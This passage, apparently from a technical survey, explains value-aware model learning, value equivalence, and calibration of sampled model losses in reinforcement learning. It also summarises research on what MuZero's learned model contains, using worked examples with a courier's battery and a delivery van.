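Iterative VAML and VaGraM are circular because the agent fits the model to a value estimate that it computed, at least in part, with an earlier model. Suppose an agent trained with iterative VAML in the previous section's key-and-door world has a value estimate that gives no credit for carrying the key. States with and without the key then have equal value, so the loss doesn't penalize a model for wrongly predicting that the agent fails to pick up the key. In such a model, no simulated path leads through the door. The next value estimate, computed with this model, again gives no credit for the key, and an agent that acts on it has no reason to go near the key and collect better data. In the extreme case, before the agent has found any reward, the estimate is the same everywhere and every model has zero loss, as with Farahmand's constant functions.

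This loop is avoidable. If each round's fit is exact, value spreads back from the goal one step per round, first to the open door, then to standing at the door with the key, then to picking up the key, so each transition starts to affect the loss in time for the model to learn it. This process fails if a step is missing from the data, the model cannot represent it, or the value network does not learn its value. Likelihood training does not depend on this process because it fits the pickup whatever its estimated value, although it may still give a rare event too little weight.

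The original VAML avoids the loop because its worst case covers value functions that the agent has not yet computed, but the resulting loss is conservative and hard to minimize. Iterative VAML relies on new real transitions in every round, which correct the model where the current value estimate differs between outcomes but not where it is flat. In VaGraM, a wrong estimate can put the training weight in the wrong places, but the target is still the recorded next state. In the pendulum test, its neural network learned much the same predictions as one trained on squared error. Flat estimates are still a problem for VaGraM, because slopes near zero remove almost all of the training signal. TOM replaces the loop through values with a weaker one through the policy, since a poor policy gets a model that is accurate mainly in the places that policy visits.

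An agent can also weaken the loop by changing how it trains its value function. The agents in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) train the value function on an equal mix of real and simulated next states, so errors in the model affect only part of the training data.

### Why a sampled loss can prefer a false model

The 2025 paper is mainly about a different fault, which remains even when the value function is correct and the data are plentiful. The VAML loss compares averages, but an agent with a large network usually estimates the model's average by drawing next states from the model, often only one. For a single draw ŝ′, the expected loss is

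E (V(ŝ′) − V(s′))² = (E V(ŝ′) − V(s′))² + Var V(ŝ′)

The variance at the end favours models whose predictions vary little in value, whether or not the real outcomes do, so it does not measure accuracy. Voelcker and colleagues call such a loss uncalibrated, meaning that a model can minimise it without minimising the loss it stands in for.

The courier's battery is random enough to show the effect. After an hour of delivering, the true model gives the charged state a probability of 0.6. Its average value is right, but the variance term adds 0.6 × 0.4 × 7.3² = 12.8 to its loss. A model in which the battery never runs down has no variance, but it gets the average wrong by 0.4 × 7.3 = 2.9 euros, which adds 8.5 when squared. The real outcomes add the same amount of noise to both losses, so the sampled loss is lower for the model in which the battery never runs down. An agent that planned with this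 model would value a charged battery at 100 euros instead of 73.5.

Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting an estimate of the variance, which takes at least two draws from the model. The model can supply as many draws as needed. A similar bias in older methods is hard to remove because the extra draws would have to come from the real environment, where the agent usually gets only one outcome per step. With the correction, the true battery model has the lowest loss again.

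The model's randomness causes the bias. A deterministic model has no variance, so its loss is calibrated even in a random environment. The earlier model that always predicted a half-full battery, worth 70.6 euros, gets the correct average with no penalty. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a deterministic model exists whenever the state space is connected and the transitions, state encoding and values are all continuous. The proof covers only one-step predictions, and training may still fail to find such a model.

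Some agents, including MuZero, a game-playing program with a learned model, use a version of the loss that also trains the value function. In that version, randomness causes a further error that the correction can't fully remove. The model's draw and the real outcome are independent, so the courier's model may draw "low" in an hour when the real battery stayed charged, and training then pulls the value of a low battery toward that of a charged one. If the agent learned only from hours of delivering on a charged battery, both values would end at the average, 70.6, even with a perfect model, and the courier would have no reason to recharge. Voelcker and colleagues therefore advise using the corrected loss only for the model and training the value function by ordinary Bellman updates.

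Voelcker and colleagues checked the theory on a thousand small, randomly generated environments per setting. The correction made no difference in nearly deterministic environments, but it gave the most accurate values as randomness grew. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic environments, because the models started training with highly random predictions. They also tested seven simulated tasks with humanoid and dog bodies. On the humanoid tasks, the correction clearly helped the MuZero-style loss and helped iterative VAML less. It hardly mattered on the dog tasks, where stochastic models beat deterministic ones although the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that randomness makes a model's errors harder to exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber also used randomness for this purpose in the fireball game.

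### Accuracy terms as anchors

The inexhaustible battery and the impossible pendulum states arise because the losses do not tie the model closely enough to real outcomes. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2026) shows how to strengthen this tie in forecasting, by training models on the cost of acting on their forecasts. For each case, a solver finds the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast, and the loss is the cost of that action given the real outcome.

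The true distribution minimizes this decision loss on average, but so do many inaccurate forecasts. If a farmer should protect an orchard whenever the chance of frost exceeds 10%, forecasts of 30% and 90% lead to the same action and therefore the same loss. Training on the decision loss alone can produce any of these forecasts, including wildly inaccurate ones.

Raeth and Ludwig add the energy score, a measure of accuracy that only the true distribution minimizes on average:

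loss = (1 − w) × energy score + w × decision loss, with w below 1

Only the true distribution minimizes the combined loss, because any other forecast can at best match it on the decision loss and must do worse on the energy score. This holds for every w below 1, so in principle even a small accuracy term is enough to make the optimum unique. With limited data and a limited network, no model reaches that optimum, and w determines which errors remain.

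They tested this on an artificial problem in which outcomes cluster around 0 and 2.5 and a hazard begins above 1. When trained on the energy score alone, the model gave too little probability to the dangerous cluster and missed the points where the best level of protection changes. With w = 0.95, its actions followed the correct ones closely. With w = 1, they still did, but the forecast distribution degenerated, which a user who checked only the decisions would not have noticed.

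The accuracy term also keeps training going when the decision loss has no gradient. If the best action is already at the limit of what is allowed, such as full protection, a small change in the forecast doesn't move it, so only the energy score trains the model. A value-aware loss similarly has no gradient where the value function is flat. Voelcker and colleagues explain that many successors of MuZero add an accuracy term for this reason, so that the model can learn useful transitions while the value function is still poor. The term usually compares the model's predicted latent state, the agent's internal encoding of the situation, with the encoding of the real next state. On the humanoid tasks, iterative VAML was stable without such a term but needed one to achieve more than trivial performance.

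Raeth and Ludwig's guarantee depends on the model being able to represent the true distribution, which a deterministic model of a random environment cannot do. The accuracy term pulls such a model toward the average next encoding, while the value-aware term pulls it toward a state with the average value. Voelcker and colleagues show that the two terms agree only if value is a linear function of the encoding plus a constant. If the courier's agent encodes a charged battery as 1 and a low one as 0, the average after an hour of delivering is 0.6. But a battery at 60% may well be worth 72 euros, while the correct average value is 70.6, in which case the model has to compromise between predicting the charge and predicting its value.

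## Value equivalence: when a false model is as good as the true one

A value-aware loss scores how well a model predicts values, but many different models can get a perfect score. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which ones do. They call a model value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions F, if both give the same Bellman updates:

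R^π + γ P^π v = R̂^π + γ P̂^π v, for every policy π in Π and every function v in F

R^π and P^π are the real rewards and next-state probabilities when the agent follows π, and the hats mark the model's versions. Each function in F assigns a number to every state, and it need not be the value function of any policy. A planner that uses only these policies and functions computes the same results with the false model as with the true one.

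### Three next states

Suppose an action can lead to three next states, worth 0, 5 and 10. In the real environment, it always leads to the middle one. A false model assigns probability 0.5 to each of the other two. The average next value is 5 in the environment and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 in the model, so the Bellman updates agree as long as the model has the right reward. Maximum likelihood estimation would rule out this model because it assigns probability zero to the only outcome that ever occurs.

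The model is no longer value equivalent if F also includes a function that gives the same three states the numbers 0, 5 and 0, because the environment's average is still 5 but the model's is 0. With the numbers 0, 5 and 10, any model that gives each extreme state probability q and the middle state probability 1 − 2q has the correct average of 5. The added function rules out all of these models except the true one, which has q = 0.

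Adding a function to F does not always rule out more models. A model that gets the average right for 0, 5 and 10 also gets it right for 0, 10 and 20, because doubling the numbers doubles both the model's average and the true one. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that a model equivalent for a finite set of functions is also equivalent for all their weighted sums. The same holds for mixtures of policies. If an agent has two actions, Π needs only two policies, one that always takes the first action and one that always takes the second, to cover every policy the agent could follow.

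### How the set of acceptable models shrinks

Each policy and function adds equations that the model has to satisfy, so enlarging Π or F can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models. The true model satisfies every equation, so it is always in the set. With all policies and all functions, it is the only one left, because the functions then include those that are 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else. The average of such a function over next states is the probability of reaching that state, so a model that gets all these averages right has every transition probability right. If the agent's network cannot represent the true model, it cannot represent any value-equivalent model in this extreme case.

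Grimm and colleagues also bound how fast the set shrinks when the rewards are known. For |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the number of free parameters left in the model is at most

|S| × (|S| |A| − mk)

With 3 states, 2 actions and both actions covered, this is 3 × (6 − 2k). It falls from 12 to 6 to 0 as F grows from one function to three.

The bound is loose, because it leaves out the fact that probabilities sum to one. A transition table for 3 states and 2 actions has 6 rows of 3 probabilities. Since each row sums to one, only 12 of the 18 entries are free to begin with, and a bound of 12 after the first function rules out nothing. If we count the row sums as constraints, the bound becomes tighter, provided that no weighted sum of the functions is the same in every state:

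| Independent functions in F | Published bound | Bound when rows must sum to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The tighter count matches the example above, where each row had one free number, q, after the first function and none after the second. Adding functions cannot make up for missing policies. If Π contains only the policy that always takes the first action, the published bound never falls below 9, because nothing constrains what the model predicts for the other action.

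A designer usually wants to stop well before the set collapses, since a large set is more likely to contain a model that is easy to learn. F can stay small if the planner encounters only a narrow family of functions. The agent's own limits may keep the family narrow. For example, a planner whose value estimates are weighted sums of a few fixed features cannot distinguish a perfect model from one that is value equivalent for those features. The environment can also keep the family narrow, as in an example that Grimm and colleagues constructed with a home state and two outer states. Every arrival at home earns a reward of 1, and both outer states always lead straight home, so they always have the same value. Every Bellman update preserves this equality, so a model only needs the right probability of staying at home, and it can divide the remaining probability between the outer states in any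 way.

### Likelihood can miss an exact answer

In the same environment, maximum likelihood can select a model that gives wrong values even when a value-equivalent one is available. Suppose that some action leads from home back to home with probability 0.4, to the first outer state with probability 0.5 and to the second with probability 0.1, but the agent can only represent models in which home and the second outer state are equally likely. The maximum-likelihood model then has probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which understate the chance of staying at home. The agent can also represent the model with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which gives the correct value for every policy but has a lower likelihood because it fits the two outer states worse.

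Grimm and colleagues give a case with two actions in which the maximum-likelihood model leads to a bad decision. Action A keeps the agent at home with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.4, so A is better. Under the same restriction, no model can give staying at home a probability above 0.5, so no exact value-equivalent model exists. The maximum-likelihood model gives staying at home a probability of 0.3 under A and the correct 0.4 under B, so a planner using it chooses B. Training for value equivalence gives 0.5 under A, the closest possible value, and the planner chooses A. With γ = 0.9, choosing B instead of A lowers the value of the home state from 7.1 to 6.1.

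These environments are built to make the point, so Grimm and colleagues also ran experiments on three standard tasks: Catch (250 states), where the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball; Four Rooms (68 states), where it walks through a small building to a rewarded square; and cartpole. In each task, they collected a million transitions with a random policy and used them to train both a value-equivalent model and a conventional one. They then planned with each model and tested the resulting policy in the real environment.

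"The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" limits the models' capacity by capping the rank of the transition table. With rank k, all the next-state distributions a model predicts for a given action are mixtures of the same k distributions. In the main comparisons on Catch and Four Rooms, the value-equivalent models did better than maximum-likelihood models at every setting, with the largest advantage at low rank. VaGraM also helped most when the network was too small to fit everything.

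In these comparisons, F consisted of the exact value functions of randomly generated policies, which Grimm and colleagues computed in the real environment and a learning agent would not have. Other runs avoided this advantage by filling F with functions that the agent's own value function could represent, and value equivalence still did better in most of these runs. In cartpole, these functions were randomly initialized neural networks. A fixed set had to be very large to work, so Grimm and colleagues drew five new networks at every training step. Random data covers small environments fairly well, so the experiments did not test what happens when a policy reaches situations the data doesn't cover.

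### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 definition leaves the choice of F to the designer. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, found a way to do without it. They require the model and the environment to agree after several Bellman updates in a row instead of after each one. Repeated updates under one policy converge to that policy's value function, whatever function they start from. In the limit, F therefore drops out, and the condition becomes

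V̂^π = V^π, for every policy π in Π

A model that meets this condition is proper value equivalent, and it can be wrong about almost everything else. Suppose a van switches between two depots every hour, earning 10 euros when it leaves the first and nothing when it leaves the second. With γ = 0.9, starting at the first depot is worth 52.6 euros and starting at the second is worth 47.4. Now take a model in which the van never moves and earns 5.26 euros an hour at the first depot or 4.74 at the second. Every transition and reward in this model is false, but its values are correct, since 5.26 / (1 − 0.9) = 52.6 and 4.74 / (1 − 0.9) = 47.4. After one update from zero, the value of the first depot is 10 in the environment and 5.26 in the model. After two updates, it is 10 in both. Grimm and colleagues use rings of states like this one in their proofs that requiring agreement only after a larger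 number of updates allows more models.

The set of proper value-equivalent models usually contains many models, even when Π contains every policy. If the colour of the parcels never affects the value of any policy, a model can predict any colour and still belong to the set. Under the 2020 definition with all functions in F, it would have to predict the colour correctly.

Grimm and colleagues prove that this permissive condition is enough for optimal planning, even if it holds only for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best deterministic policy in the model is not the best in the environment. Then some other deterministic policy has a higher real value in at least one state. The model gives both policies their real values, so the other policy also has a higher value in that state in the model. This contradicts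 the assumption that the first policy is the best in the model.

The proof relies on Π containing every deterministic policy. If one is missing, it may be the only optimal policy, and the model may undervalue it. The version of Four Rooms in the 2021 paper has 104 states and 4 actions, which makes 4¹⁰⁴, or about 4 × 10⁶², deterministic policies, too many to check in practice.

Grimm and colleagues instead trained models of this small world on a pool of 100,000 policies. They started 120 random models for each of six conditions, which required agreement after 1, 30, 40, 50 or 60 updates or in the limit, and trained each model for 500,000 steps. Conditions that required agreement only after more updates produced models that differed more from one another, and more of those models led to an optimal policy. When the researchers ran the environment's best policy in one of the proper value-equivalent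 models, the simulated agent often moved diagonally, which the real environment doesn't allow. They also limited the rank of the models. As the rank fell, models trained on deterministic policies supported better planning than models trained on randomized ones. The theory suggests this result because the condition for deterministic policies admits more models.

### The link to MuZero's loss

MuZero does not aim at value equivalence explicitly, but its loss pushes in that direction. From a recorded state, its model simulates K steps using the actions that the agent really took. The loss compares the reward and value predicted after each step with targets taken from the record. For a simplified version of this loss, Grimm and colleagues prove that

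C × (average loss) ≥ (error in proper value equivalence for the current policy)²

where C is a constant. The error on the right is the average difference between the policy's true value function and the result of updating that function K times with the model. It is zero if the model is proper value equivalent for that policy on the states it visits, so lowering MuZero's loss lowers a ceiling on the error. The proof replaces MuZero's categorical predictions with single numbers and ignores the difference between the values from its search and those from its network. It also assumes that the worst error in the value function is at most a fixed multiple of the average error.

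The upper bound does not always reach zero, because in a random environment the randomness of outcomes keeps the loss above zero however good the model is. The proof discards this part of the loss, so the inequality still allows a model that is not equivalent. Voelcker and colleagues found the same gap when they showed that a false model can have the lowest sampled loss.

The other limitation is that the inequality covers only one policy, while the planning theorem requires value equivalence for all deterministic policies. The courier's optimistic model assigns the old policy of recharging a low battery exactly its true value, so it is proper value equivalent for that policy, but planning with the model led to a much worse policy. The inequality also doesn't establish whether MuZero's trained model is value equivalent even for MuZero's own policy, which has to be tested empirically.

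Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by making MuZero's model also predict the values of earlier policies. They stored the value and policy parts of the network every 50 updates, kept 128 of these copies, and added a loss that trains the model to predict each stored value function. They then compared MuZero with and without this loss on 57 Atari games, using 500 million frames per game and three runs each. The added loss raised the average final score in 32 games, lowered it in 21 and left it unchanged in 4. In Seaquest the score rose from 27,530 to 141,725, while in Robotank it fell from 53 to 25. A statistical test across all the games favoured the new version, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.044).

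### What happens when the reward changes

These guarantees concern one reward function. If the reward changes, the same policies have new values, which a model that matched the old values may not match. Suppose the van's employer starts paying 10 euros for leaving the second depot and nothing for leaving the first. The first depot is now worth 47.4 euros and the second 52.6. A planner that enters the new pay rates into the old model, in which the van never moves, computes 0 for the first depot and 100 for the second. It would pay up to 100 euros to start at the second depot instead of the first, although the true difference is 5.26 euros.

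A model that satisfies the 2020 definition can remain useful when the reward changes. If its rewards are right, it predicts the correct average next value for every function in F, whatever the agent's reward. A planner that knows the new reward can therefore still use the model, as long as every function it computes along the way is a weighted sum of functions in F. In the three-state example, the model still works for a reward that makes the next states worth 0, 10 and 20, but not for one that makes them worth 0, 5 and 0. Proper value equivalence gives no such guarantee, because errors in the model's rewards and transitions may cancel out under the old reward but not under the new one.

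Another weakness is that a model may predict anything for a feature that has never affected value. In Wang and colleagues' key-and-door world, the fixed colour was such a feature until the task changed. Experiments are needed to measure how much performance agents with learned models lose when the reward changes.

Grimm and colleagues make no claim about changed rewards. Even for a fixed reward, they list as open questions how approximate equivalence affects planning and what can be guaranteed when Π and F are arbitrary sets. A designer who uses a value-equivalent model therefore has to know in advance which rewards and policies the agent will need the model for.

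### Agents that must succeed at many goals

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a model should capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. But an agent with many purposes may need to capture nearly everything. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that succeeds at enough different goals has learned an accurate model of its environment, whether or not its designers gave it one.

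Their agent is a policy that receives a goal along with the history so far and chooses an action without randomizing. A simple goal is to reach some state, or take some action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals put these in sequence or offer a choice between sequences, and a goal's depth n is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent must be able to observe it fully and get from any state to any other, and its probabilities must not change over time. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. From such an agent's choices alone, Richens and colleagues can compute an estimate P̂ of each real transition probability P, with an error of at most

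|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the courier must deliver ten times on a charged battery, recharging whenever necessary, and must choose beforehand between two goals: the battery stays charged at most r times, or more than r times. A courier who always picks the likelier goal chooses "more than r" when r is small and "at most r" when r is large. If the true probability is 0.6, the switch comes between r = 5 and r = 6, because the chance of at most five is 37% and the chance of at most six is 62%. The probability can therefore be estimated from the switching point, and more trials make the estimate more precise. A courier with a failure rate above zero may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less accurate.

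For a transition with probability 0.6 and an agent that fails 10% of the time relative to the best, the error bound is 0.24 at depth 10, 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.007 at depth 10,000. The bound is weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. At depth 100, a transition with a true probability of 0.001 has an error bound of about 0.005, five times its probability, so an agent can be competent by this standard without knowing that a rare event can occur.

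Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on random experience. However much training they had, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell with goal depth at about the theorem's worst-case rate. The test is small, but it suggests that the result doesn't depend on the agent being competent at every goal.

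The chance of achieving a goal is a kind of value function, with success as the reward, and each goal rules out models that would lead the agent to choose badly. A longer list of goals therefore leaves fewer models, just as a larger F does in Grimm and colleagues' theory. If F contains only constant functions, the transitions can be anything, so there is almost nothing to learn. Richens and colleagues prove something similar for an agent that pursues only goals it must reach at the next step. This agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, so it can act perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about any transition probability.

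Value equivalence is an exact condition on a model that the designer has chosen to build. Richens and colleagues instead start from success in the real environment, and a model-free agent can satisfy their condition too. Their result leaves some uncertainty at any finite depth. They point out that the policy contains the information in the model, but that the agent may not use it for planning.

Randomness in the agent's choices weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. An agent that tossed a coin between the two bets and then pursued its choice well would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and we could learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves a version of the theorem for randomizing agents whose failure rate is below one half, and extends the result to environments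 that the agent can only partly observe.

None of this applies to an agent trained on a single reward, which can keep a false model indefinitely as long as the reward never depends on what the model gets wrong. But the theorem does limit how false the model of a broadly competent planner can be. Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent has to do well according to its own model instead of in the real environment. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model, with the same bound on the error. If an agent does well by both standards, its beliefs and the real probabilities must both be close to the same estimate, and so to each other. If it does well only according to its own model, someone who knew the real probabilities could compare them with the recovered beliefs to find the agent's errors. Recovering those beliefs would require offering the agent a long series of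 artificial bets, which it would have to act on as it does on its ordinary goals.

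## MuZero: what a model trained only on reward, value and policy contains

MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind published in 2019, is the best-known agent with a goal-shaped world model. Its model is trained to predict rewards, values and policies, but not observations. Several research groups have since examined trained copies to find out what the model contains.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero on AlphaZero, an earlier program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches ahead using a simulator of the game's exact rules, which MuZero replaces with a learned model.

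### Three networks and a search

The model consists of three neural networks. The representation network h turns the recent observations into a latent state, which is a block of numbers. In Go the observations are the last eight board positions, and in Atari games they are the last 32 screen images together with the actions that led to them. The dynamics network g takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction network f takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy, which gives each action a probability:

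s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

To choose an action, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures, with the present latent state as its root. It does this in a series of simulations. Each simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree, taking in every latent state the action with the highest score

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average return that earlier simulations found through this action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P, the policy prior, is the probability that the prediction network's policy gives to the action. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken the action, N(s) is the total number of actions taken from that state, and c is a factor that starts at 1.25 and grows slowly. The score therefore favours actions with high average returns and actions with a high policy prior that the search has seldom tried.

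When a simulation reaches an action that is new to the tree, the search calls the dynamics network once to get the reward and next latent state, then calls the prediction network to evaluate that state. It then updates the averages along the path. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. After the simulations, MuZero picks an action at random, with probabilities that depend on how often the search took each action from the root.

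AlphaZero's simulator also supplied the list of legal moves and detected when a game had ended. MuZero gets the legal moves only at the root of its search tree. Deeper in the tree, the search can consider illegal moves and moves after the game is over. Schrittwieser and colleagues relied on the network to learn quickly to give low probability to actions that don't appear in its training games.

### A loss without observations

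For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes its starting point and runs the dynamics network forward for K = 5 steps with the actions that the agent really took. The loss compares three predictions at each step with targets from the record:

loss = Σₖ [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + c‖θ‖²

The reward target is the observed reward. The value target is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the discounted sum of the next few rewards plus the value that the search later found. The policy has to match how often the search took each action at that point in the game, so the policy network gradually learns to reproduce the search's results. The last term of the loss keeps the parameters θ small.

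Suppose MuZero learns from the courier's notebook, which includes the sequence "deliver, recharge, deliver" with rewards of 10, 0 and 10 euros. The model has to output these rewards, along with the right values and policies. The loss does not include the battery states "charged" and "low", so the network may represent the battery in any form that produces the right outputs. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". MuZero thus puts value equivalence into practice, and because its dynamics network is deterministic, it avoids the calibration fault that sampled value losses have in random environments.

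In 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a record for average performance across 57 Atari games. The 2026 survey *World Models* cites these results to illustrate that latent states built for a task can outperform those built to reconstruct observations.

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that how much MuZero's play depends on its learned model varies by game, which high scores alone do not show. In Go, the trained MuZero played as well as a search with the perfect simulator, even with 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, more search helped only a little, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. MuZero already played well there with a single simulation, which means choosing moves from the policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the Atari models were less accurate, but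 they did not measure this.

### Accurate where the agent already goes

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured what MuZero's model contains. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. All three environments were deterministic, as MuZero's model assumes. They saved each agent's networks at several stages of training.

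Their measure tests the model's reward predictions and leaves out the value network. For a given state and a sequence of h actions, they added up the discounted rewards that the environment really gives and compared the sum with the one that the model predicts:

error = | Σₖ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ − Σₖ γᵏ r̂ₜ₊ₖ |, for k = 0 to h − 1

In Cart Pole, for example, the agent earns one point for every step the pole stays up. If a sequence of eight actions drops the pole after five steps and the model fails to predict the fall, it predicts 7.9 points instead of 5.0, an error of 2.9. To evaluate a whole policy, He and colleagues averaged the differences over the action sequences the policy would produce, so errors in opposite directions could cancel.

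The test is stricter than proper value equivalence. The model in which the van never moves has exactly the right values, but it would fail the test because it predicts 5.26 euros for an hour that really earns 10. But MuZero's loss includes the reward at every step, so the test checks only for what the training was meant to produce.

He and colleagues began with the easiest case, the agent's own behaviour policy in states it visits. They looked no further ahead than the model had in training, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily with longer ones in all three environments. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

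The researchers ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The less likely the sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. This held in all three environments throughout training, and the effect seemed to grow over time, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less random and so covered fewer alternatives.

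Many of those sequences are ones that no sensible policy would choose, so an agent might lose little by misjudging them. He and colleagues therefore also used the model from one stage of an agent's training to evaluate its policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the policies earn similar rewards within five steps. Over a 50-step horizon, the errors grew and the pattern remained.

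The result matters because an agent plans in order to find a better policy than the one it has. If the model undervalues that better policy, a deeper search in the model will not find it.

### How the policy prior hides the errors

He et al. then tested how useful these models are for planning. They replaced the value network in the search with random play inside the model, so that a good value network could not make up for a bad model. They ran the search with the learned model and with the true one, each with and without the policy prior. In the runs without the prior, which they call free search, every action had the same prior probability.

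| Search with the learned model | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free search | Works to some degree, far below the true model | Fails completely | Fails completely |
| With the policy prior | Better than the policy network alone, given enough simulations | Better than the policy network alone, given enough simulations | No better than the policy network alone |

Even where search improved on the policy network, the gain was much smaller than with the true model. The complete MuZero agent, which also uses its value network, played substantially better with search than without throughout training. He and colleagues point out that some of this gain may come from the value network rather than the model.

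Because of the formula for choosing actions, the prior can keep the search away from the model's errors. Suppose the courier's policy network assigns 99% probability to recharging when the battery is low and 1% to delivering, and the model wrongly predicts that the battery will often recover during deliveries. Suppose also that recharging has a rescaled value of 0.5, an untried action counts as 0, and the search adds no random noise to the prior. With Schrittwieser and colleagues' constants, the search first tries delivering after about 1,600 simulations. With equal priors, it would try delivering on the third simulation. A search of 50 simulations with the learned prior would therefore never reach the model's error.

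MuZero's policy network learns to copy the search's choices, these choices produce the training data, and the model is most accurate where it has the most data. The policy network's prior is therefore high roughly where the model is reliable, which helps protect the search from the model's errors. He et al. checked this on Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps. With the prior, the search stayed closer to the policy network's choices, and the model made smaller errors along the simulated paths than in search without the prior.

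The prior thus has a similar effect to the penalties that agents use when they learn from a fixed dataset, although nobody designed it for this purpose and MuZero does not estimate its own uncertainty. The drawback is also similar, because a search that rarely leaves familiar actions is rarely misled by errors in the model but is less likely to find better actions.

These experiments used small, deterministic tasks and plain MuZero. He and colleagues warn that their conclusions do not carry over directly to agents with additional losses. They hypothesize that such losses might help a model generalize when data are scarce by providing a richer training signal.

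### Looking inside the latent states

Reward errors show that the model is wrong, but not what it represents. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) examined the model's representations in MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to swing back and forth in a valley to get up the hill. The true state consists of two numbers, the car's position and velocity. The latent state in the visualizations had four, which the researchers projected into three dimensions.

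The trained network largely recovered the grid of positions and velocities, although no part of the loss directly requires it. The value of a state in MountainCar depends on both position and velocity, so training on value encourages the model to represent them. The grid was distorted, with states of similar value close together and states with similar positions and velocities far apart if it takes many steps to get from one to the other.

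The researchers then plotted one successful drive in the latent space in two ways. For the first path, they encoded each real observation along the way. For the second, they encoded only the starting point and let the dynamics network produce all the later latent states. The paths should coincide, but the second ran through a quite different region of the latent space, and the same thing happened repeatedly in other runs. MuZero's loss doesn't require the paths to agree, since the prediction network can learn to give correct outputs in both regions.

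This kind of divergence does not by itself make the model's predictions false. To test whether the imagined states were still useful, de Vries and colleagues "blindfolded" their agents, giving them real observations only at intervals so that they had to rely on imagined latent states in between. All the agents still solved MountainCar with one observation every ten steps, although their training had run the model forward only three steps at a time. One agent managed with gaps of 200 steps, but the researchers ran this test only once per setting. The divergence may still be harmful in another way, because what a network learns about real states does not automatically carry over to imagined ones.

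De Vries and colleagues tried two extra losses to bring the imagined and encoded latent paths together. One pulls each imagined latent state toward the encoding of the real next observation. The other trains a decoder, a network that reconstructs the observation from the imagined latent state. Neither helped on Cart Pole, which plain MuZero solved about 75% of the time. On MountainCar both made learning faster, especially the first, although plain MuZero reached the same final performance. They attribute the difference to the rewards, which are frequent in Cart Pole but come only at the goal in MountainCar, so the ordinary loss gives the model little to learn from at first.

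Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, used a decoder to turn MuZero's latent states back into pictures. They trained MuZero on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. In the board games, the decoded boards were accurate after a few imagined steps but blurry after 20. Still, when the researchers imagined a whole game from its first position, the decoded game followed the real one closely. In the Atari games, the decoded game followed the real one for only five steps at a time, the length of the sequences used in training. The decoded pictures were least accurate for small moving objects, such as the ball in Breakout and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. Guei and colleagues link the difference between the board games and Atari to the visual complexity of the Atari screens.

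Their decoder trained together with the agent, so its loss also shaped the latent states. The pictures therefore show what a latent state can hold when it is also trained for reconstruction, and they are weak evidence about a MuZero trained on reward, value and policy alone. The decoder had little effect on playing strength. With a decoder, the agent scored higher in Ms. Pacman (4,529 against 3,733) and lower in Breakout (359 against 383). In a separate test on Breakout, the decoded pictures from the highest-scoring agent (384) were mostly wrong. Its loss gave the decoder the least weight, so the decoder may have learned badly, and the latent state may still contain the information.

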